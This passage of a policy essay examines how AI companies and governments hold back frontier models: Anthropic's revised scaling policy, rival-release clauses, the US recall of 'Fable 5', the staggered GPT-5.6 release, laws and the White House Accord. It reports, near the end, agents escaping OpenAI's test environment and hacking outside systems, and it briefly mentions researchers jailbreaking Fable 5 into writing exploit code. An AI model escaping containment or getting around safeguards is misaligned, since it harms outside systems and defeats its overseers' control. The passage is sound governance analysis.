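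Anthropic earned less from restricted release than it might have, because it gave Glasswing members free credits. Internal use probably does more to ease the commercial pressure to end a hold, since the company gets much of the model's value without releasing it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can try to protect itself from this pressure by promising in advance to hold. In September 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature and stressed that it was acting unilaterally.

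The 2023 text anticipated commercial pressure. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training or "an extended delay between training and deployment". Existing customers would keep the models they already had. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out citing other companies' dangerous language models to justify its own, because that could start a race to the bottom. It allowed for substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

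Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 1, September 2023 | Version 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are late | Anthropic pauses training or delays deployment | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
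| Rivals' models are dangerous | No excuse, short of an extreme emergency | Anthropic may weigh them, but must explain how |
| Money | Finances must be able to support a pause | No such promise among the governance commitments |
| Reporting | Evaluation results, where possible | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months, with outside review in some cases |

The remaining promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those able to fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own model, it will delay until it at least matches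 their protections.

Commercial pressure is greatest in the situation between these two, when several competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay then. In terms of the payoff table, it has committed to hold when it has a large lead or when p is close to 1. This is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, but the second commitment would apply only if competitors gave Anthropic strong evidence of their own safety.

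#### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

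In its announcement, Anthropic added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly in any case. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models on its own, and Anthropic did not want to solve that problem by defining the requirements loosely enough to meet easily.

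In its *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month, Anthropic also judged that its continued development and deployment passed a cost-benefit test for society, partly because they kept it in a position to do beneficial things. This argument has some merit, because a company with no leading model has less influence over how others build theirs. But by the same reasoning, every lost customer counts as a small loss for safety. That makes it hard for outsiders, and perhaps for Anthropic's own staff, to tell whether the company ended a hold to make money or to reduce risk.

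#### The critics' replies

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless, and many expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not to let it interfere much with its business plans. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, recommended that Anthropic reverse changes it had made in version 3 of the policy. The index also found that the companies' policies "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

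The 2023 text supports the critics on an important point, because Anthropic did not make its promise conditional on what competitors did. The footnote shows that it had considered dangerous rival models and rejected them as an excuse. In Anthropic's favour, it had always described the policy as open to revision, and it changed the promise publicly, before reaching the capability levels at which it thought the old requirements might be impossible to meet. Still, outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company may withdraw before keeping it becomes expensive. Keeping the financial promise would have been expensive by 2026, since $895 billion in spending commitments is hard to reconcile with a long delay.

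Anthropic soon held a model back anyway. On 2 April, it clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and five days later it announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview. The policy did not require that hold, because none of the four danger thresholds in version 3 concerns hacking. A company can therefore hold a model back without having promised to, but when a hold is entirely voluntary, outsiders have no written standard for judging whether it ended too soon.

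### Clauses that respond to a rival's release

OpenAI and Google both allow for the possibility that a competitor will release a dangerous model first. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

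Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only days before GPT-6 Astra came out. This was arguably the kind of release OpenAI had in mind for its escape clause. OpenAI still released Astra with strict limits on hacking, so a company with an escape clause won't necessarily use it.

Google's version is easier to use because it is part of the company's ordinary release decisions. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If similar models have few protections, the framework treats the extra risk from releasing Google's model as probably low. Google can also accept its security against theft as adequate if it matches other developers' security for similar models. The section on accepting risk doesn't require Google to announce that a competitor's model influenced its decision.

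The reasoning behind both clauses is sound for a single release, because a hold prevents little harm once attackers can get equal help elsewhere. But when several companies reason this way, the first to release an unprotected model gives the second a reason to relax its safeguards, and together they give the third a stronger reason. Each can be right that its own release adds little harm, yet the public ends up with three poorly protected models instead of one. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, especially the requirement to announce an adjustment, which would give competitors and critics a chance to object.

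These clauses also make older counts of company policies less reassuring. METR's December 2025 survey lists Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause two months later.

### Whether pressure has ended holds

Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Nolan's report establishes only that order of events, not that the filing influenced the release, though a new flagship product would help a company preparing for an IPO. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it had become more confident in the safeguards. She also said that Anthropic had wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we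 could". That suggests haste, although the resulting safeguards were overcautious rather than weak.

Other decisions are hard to explain if commercial pressure always prevails. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though, according to Gangwar, people expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the news broke a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. That was a particularly bad time to lose a flagship model. But OpenAI already had three new GPT-6 models on sale, and Astra's faults would have mainly affected OpenAI's own customers, so commercial interest may have favoured cancelling it.

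Anthropic's decision to stop most work on new product features during its April security effort is better evidence, because customers would have seen little direct benefit. The company gave up future products to protect weights and data. But it did so during its fastest quarter of growth in 2026, when it could best afford to.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from that month to January 2027 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei wanted the time to improve weight security and alignment, and was prepared to extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve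 later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

News outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Rojas quotes Amodei's essay on pretraining and adds that the models already on sale are unaffected. If the pause affects only new models, Anthropic loses little revenue immediately, and most of the loss will come when the next model reaches customers late.

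Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it had paused a release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or liked the prospect of lower spending on computing that winter. We can't tell which from one day's share price, but the rise is evidence against the assumption that investors will punish any delay. Nolan also notes that AI safety researchers and campaigners had been increasingly critical of Anthropic, so the company had a reputation to repair. A company that markets itself as careful faces some commercial pressure to wait.

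### How long companies have waited

Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview lasted up to 105 days, the longest of 2026 with known dates, compared with 27 for Astra. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months in 2022 and 2023, when few competitors had anything similar to sell. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that OpenAI postponed an open-weight model indefinitely in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI published its open-weight models the following month.

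These few cases come from companies with other popular models to sell and investors willing to fund them. A company with a single product or falling sales would find the same hold much harder to sustain, and might never announce that it had considered one.

The dates also don't show how long Anthropic and OpenAI would have been willing to wait, because both released their models once they judged the safeguards good enough. If Fable 5's safeguards had needed another six months, Anthropic might have waited, or it might have decided that weaker ones were enough. OpenAI came closest to such a choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a replacement on the way. There is good evidence that a leading company will accept a hold of about three and a half months, but hardly any that it would wait the year or more that an unprepared developer could need.

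## Government orders, laws and agreements that impose or prolong a hold

A government can keep a model off the market after the company would otherwise have released it, because lost sales matter much less to a company that would face criminal penalties for the release. Governments have less control over theft of the model or the arrival of an equivalent one from abroad, either of which would also end the benefit of a hold. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model already on sale and pressed OpenAI to delay another. Both restrictions ended within three weeks.

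### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, with the classifiers it had prepared while holding back Mythos Preview. US officials had helped test the model, and a person close to the company said the officials had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing, then found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June.

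Lutnick issued the order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, apparently the first use of the Act's power over emerging technologies. It took effect immediately and required Anthropic to get a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere, or to give any foreign national access to them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

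Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Anthropic thought the evidence was much too weak for a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later reported that, in its own tests, GPT-5.5 and other less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also supported the company in an open letter.

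Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique anyway. It reported that the classifier stopped the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

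The government attached conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on protocols for these and future models and to tell them about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic could repair the safeguard this quickly because it already had classifiers in its production systems and staff who knew how to train them. A developer without either might have had to keep its model off the market for many months. The government can forbid a release until a safeguard works, but its order doesn't shorten the time needed to build one.

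### Why the recall would fail for an open-weight model

Every request to Fable 5 went through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic could therefore cut off all customers by closing the service, and could add a new classifier before reopening it.

A government has to impose a hold on an open-weight model before publication. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people could have copied them before the letter arrived. The US government could have ordered Anthropic to take down the files, but copies would have kept running elsewhere without the new classifier. A foreign developer such as Z.ai might not obey a US order at all.

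Export-control specialists told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how customers use a hosted model. Sending someone abroad a copy of the weights looks much more like an ordinary export. The government's legal case was therefore weakest for hosted models, the kind it could most easily recall. Still, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to treat remote access as covered, and its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a business might need to block any internal tool that passed a foreign employee's requests to the models. Anthropic complied with the order while disputing the reasons for it.

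### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not planned to limit access to the model.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to "a small group of trusted partners" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number at about 20. It is unclear who chose them. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but Tom's Hardware reported that the government had picked them and was granting access case by case (*OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026).

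No law required OpenAI to wait. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up early government access to powerful models, but participation was voluntary and officials had not finished the details. Quartz (2026) noted that a government-curated list of customers went beyond that order. Tom's Hardware also cited sources who said that Lutnick had called Altman to warn against a public release without approval. The reported call came two weeks after the Fable 5 letter, which gave Altman good reason to take it seriously.

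CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a "green light" from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That accurately describes the June order, but the recall had shown that the government could act against a release it disliked.

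The delay may have improved the product. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, and he called their technical abilities impressive. But he had an interest in staying on good terms with them. OpenAI had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the safeguards before the preview, so this restriction, like the one on Fable 5, was imposed on a company that had done most of the preparation.

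### What the law requires before release

The June order, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all set out steps for developers of the most powerful models. Some provisions apply before a model is released, but they mostly concern planning, reporting and security. None of the four simply requires a developer to hold a model until the government approves it.

| Measure | Trigger | Internal use | Weight security |
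|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | No provision | Covers the access given to government |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Developer must assess the risks and send summaries to the state | Developer must publish its approach to securing unreleased weights |
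| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | Model on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Purely internal models largely exempt | Developer must protect the model and its hardware |
| EU code of practice | Developer signs the code | Signatory continues only if it judges the risk acceptable | Protection lasts until the weights are published or deleted |

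#### The June executive order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision during development. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before a restricted release to other trusted partners.

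The order provides these 30 days for access and does not require the model to be held back afterwards if the tests go badly. It also forbids using this part of the order to create compulsory licences or approvals for new models. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry wanted 14. Anthropic's safeguards took at least 12.5 months, so even 90 days would have covered only about a quarter of that minimum. A month is enough to test finished safeguards and perhaps correct a fault in them.

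The order addresses one weakness of Project Glasswing, the shortage of repairs. It directs the Treasury to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws, decides which to fix first and coordinates the patches. If the clearinghouse works, defenders could get more done in each month of a hold.

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. By default, developers also send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. A separate report on each new model isn't due until the developer releases it, so that requirement has no effect during a hold.

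SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise to delay becomes enforceable if the developer has written it into the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The developer can also change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

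New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act dropped that rule and largely follows California's approach, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Reporting an incident can help officials respond, but it can't undo an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

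#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act can apply while a model is still in training. A developer that intends to sell the model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training has passed, or will pass, the threshold for the Act's strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing severe risks. The Commission also has explicit legal power to demand that a company restrict or recall a model, as the US government did with Fable 5 using export controls.

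A company that holds a model for four months and then sells it in Europe has to meet the Act's requirements, but the exemption for purely internal models may let a company largely avoid them if it keeps a more dangerous model to itself indefinitely. This matters in practice because there is debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about reserving future models for internal use.

The code of practice comes closest to a general duty to hold a model back. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its severe risks are acceptable, and they make the first judgement about that. The code is voluntary, though signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act.

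### Agreements to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter had 1,224 signatures at first, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as having the tools ready if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

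This is an argument for preparing the delay itself. If governments don't work out how to verify a slowdown until they want one, they may spend the time they hoped to gain on negotiations. The statement also concerns development, which a hold on release usually doesn't restrict.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay called "An Alien Mind", published around the time of Astra's release. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. The essay doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but it carries some weight because Pachocki helps decide how the company develops its models.

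On 4 June, before either statement, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios described it as the first leading developer to do so explicitly, and reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. The case for making such a pause verifiable follows from the payoff table for two competing companies, in which each needs evidence that the other is holding back. Inspectors could supply that evidence, but they would have to check training and internal use as well as sales, because a company could stop selling new models but keep building them.

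#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a one-page agreement with Trump. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the agreement's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor also assesses them, and a committee of the board oversees the results.

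The September text had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

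Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism, and Congress was at an impasse over legislation. The accord also does not require a company to delay anything when an audit goes badly. It does cover training, so it is broader than a rule about release, and an auditor could tell a board that a hold was ending too soon. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described it as only "a start".

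The audits could also help competitors trust each other. One of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depends on evidence about its rivals. An independent audit might provide that evidence, but only if Anthropic could see its rivals' results, and the four layers don't include publishing them.

### Arbitrary power

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the interventions "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". Chilson argued that every model has weaknesses that need fixing, and that companies will delay useful products if officials can withdraw them without warning or explanation. The Fable 5 case supports this argument. Officials helped test the model and reportedly approved it, then forced it off the market three days after launch over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic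 over military uses of Claude. There is no direct evidence that the dispute influenced the recall, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because officials did not explain the order.

Government-imposed holds could also make companies less willing to report faults. Amazon's researchers tested a partner's safeguards, and their finding led to a worldwide shutdown. Other companies might keep such results quiet, or share them only with the developer.

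The best response is to define the government's power to hold back a model in law rather than abolish it. Anthropic objected to the recall but wanted governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process, and warned against making government control of access the long-term default. The developers' interest is partly commercial, since predictable rules are easier to plan around.

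Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on several measures and justify an immediate shutdown. Governments would need to check the scores themselves, because a developer has an interest in rating its own model's faults as minor.

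The June order hasn't produced this kind of transparency. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the administration's confidential framework for early access. The signatories, who ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, accepted that some details might have to stay secret but objected to secret standards. They also warned that a process shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

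### Foreign competitors

US officials can restrict Anthropic and OpenAI, but a company in another country can carry on. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that it was still unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer protections. Recalls may also make foreign customers look for other suppliers. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

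This objection is fairly weak for short restrictions. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by about 4 to 7 months, so a 19-day restriction uses up little of that lead. The objection is much stronger if a government has to impose a year-long hold because the developer prepared nothing. By the end of that year, attackers could probably download an equivalent model, and the order would mainly keep the better-protected version from ordinary customers.

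A government can stop domestic developers from taking advantage of a competitor's hold, but the US government did not do so in June. GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout the Fable 5 recall, so Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI. A rule that applied to every US developer above the same capability threshold would reduce the commercial cost of holding back. Protection against foreign competitors requires an international agreement, and Sloan doubts that such an abstract cause will attract much political support.

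### Internal use during an imposed hold

The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 overlapped with the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. During those 13 days, the government was limiting which customers could use GPT-5.6 while agents including GPT-5.6 Sol were escaping from OpenAI's test environment.

The Fable 5 letter did restrict use inside the company, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models along with foreign customers. That might reduce the risk of espionage, but a model can do the same accidental damage whatever the nationality of the employee who starts the task. The rule could also have kept foreign safety researchers from working on the problem that prompted it.

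Defenders of government action can answer that newer measures cover more than release. California requires reports on internal use, and the accord's controls are supposed to stop models from hacking real systems during both training and deployment. Courts may add some pressure, since OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion under a California computer fraud law. A company that expects to pay for such damage has a stronger reason to secure its tests before running them.

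These measures still rely heavily on how executives respond when someone raises a concern. On the day the companies signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary of that report, executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor who reports to an independent board committee could make such warnings harder to ignore, if the auditor hears about them before the test begins.
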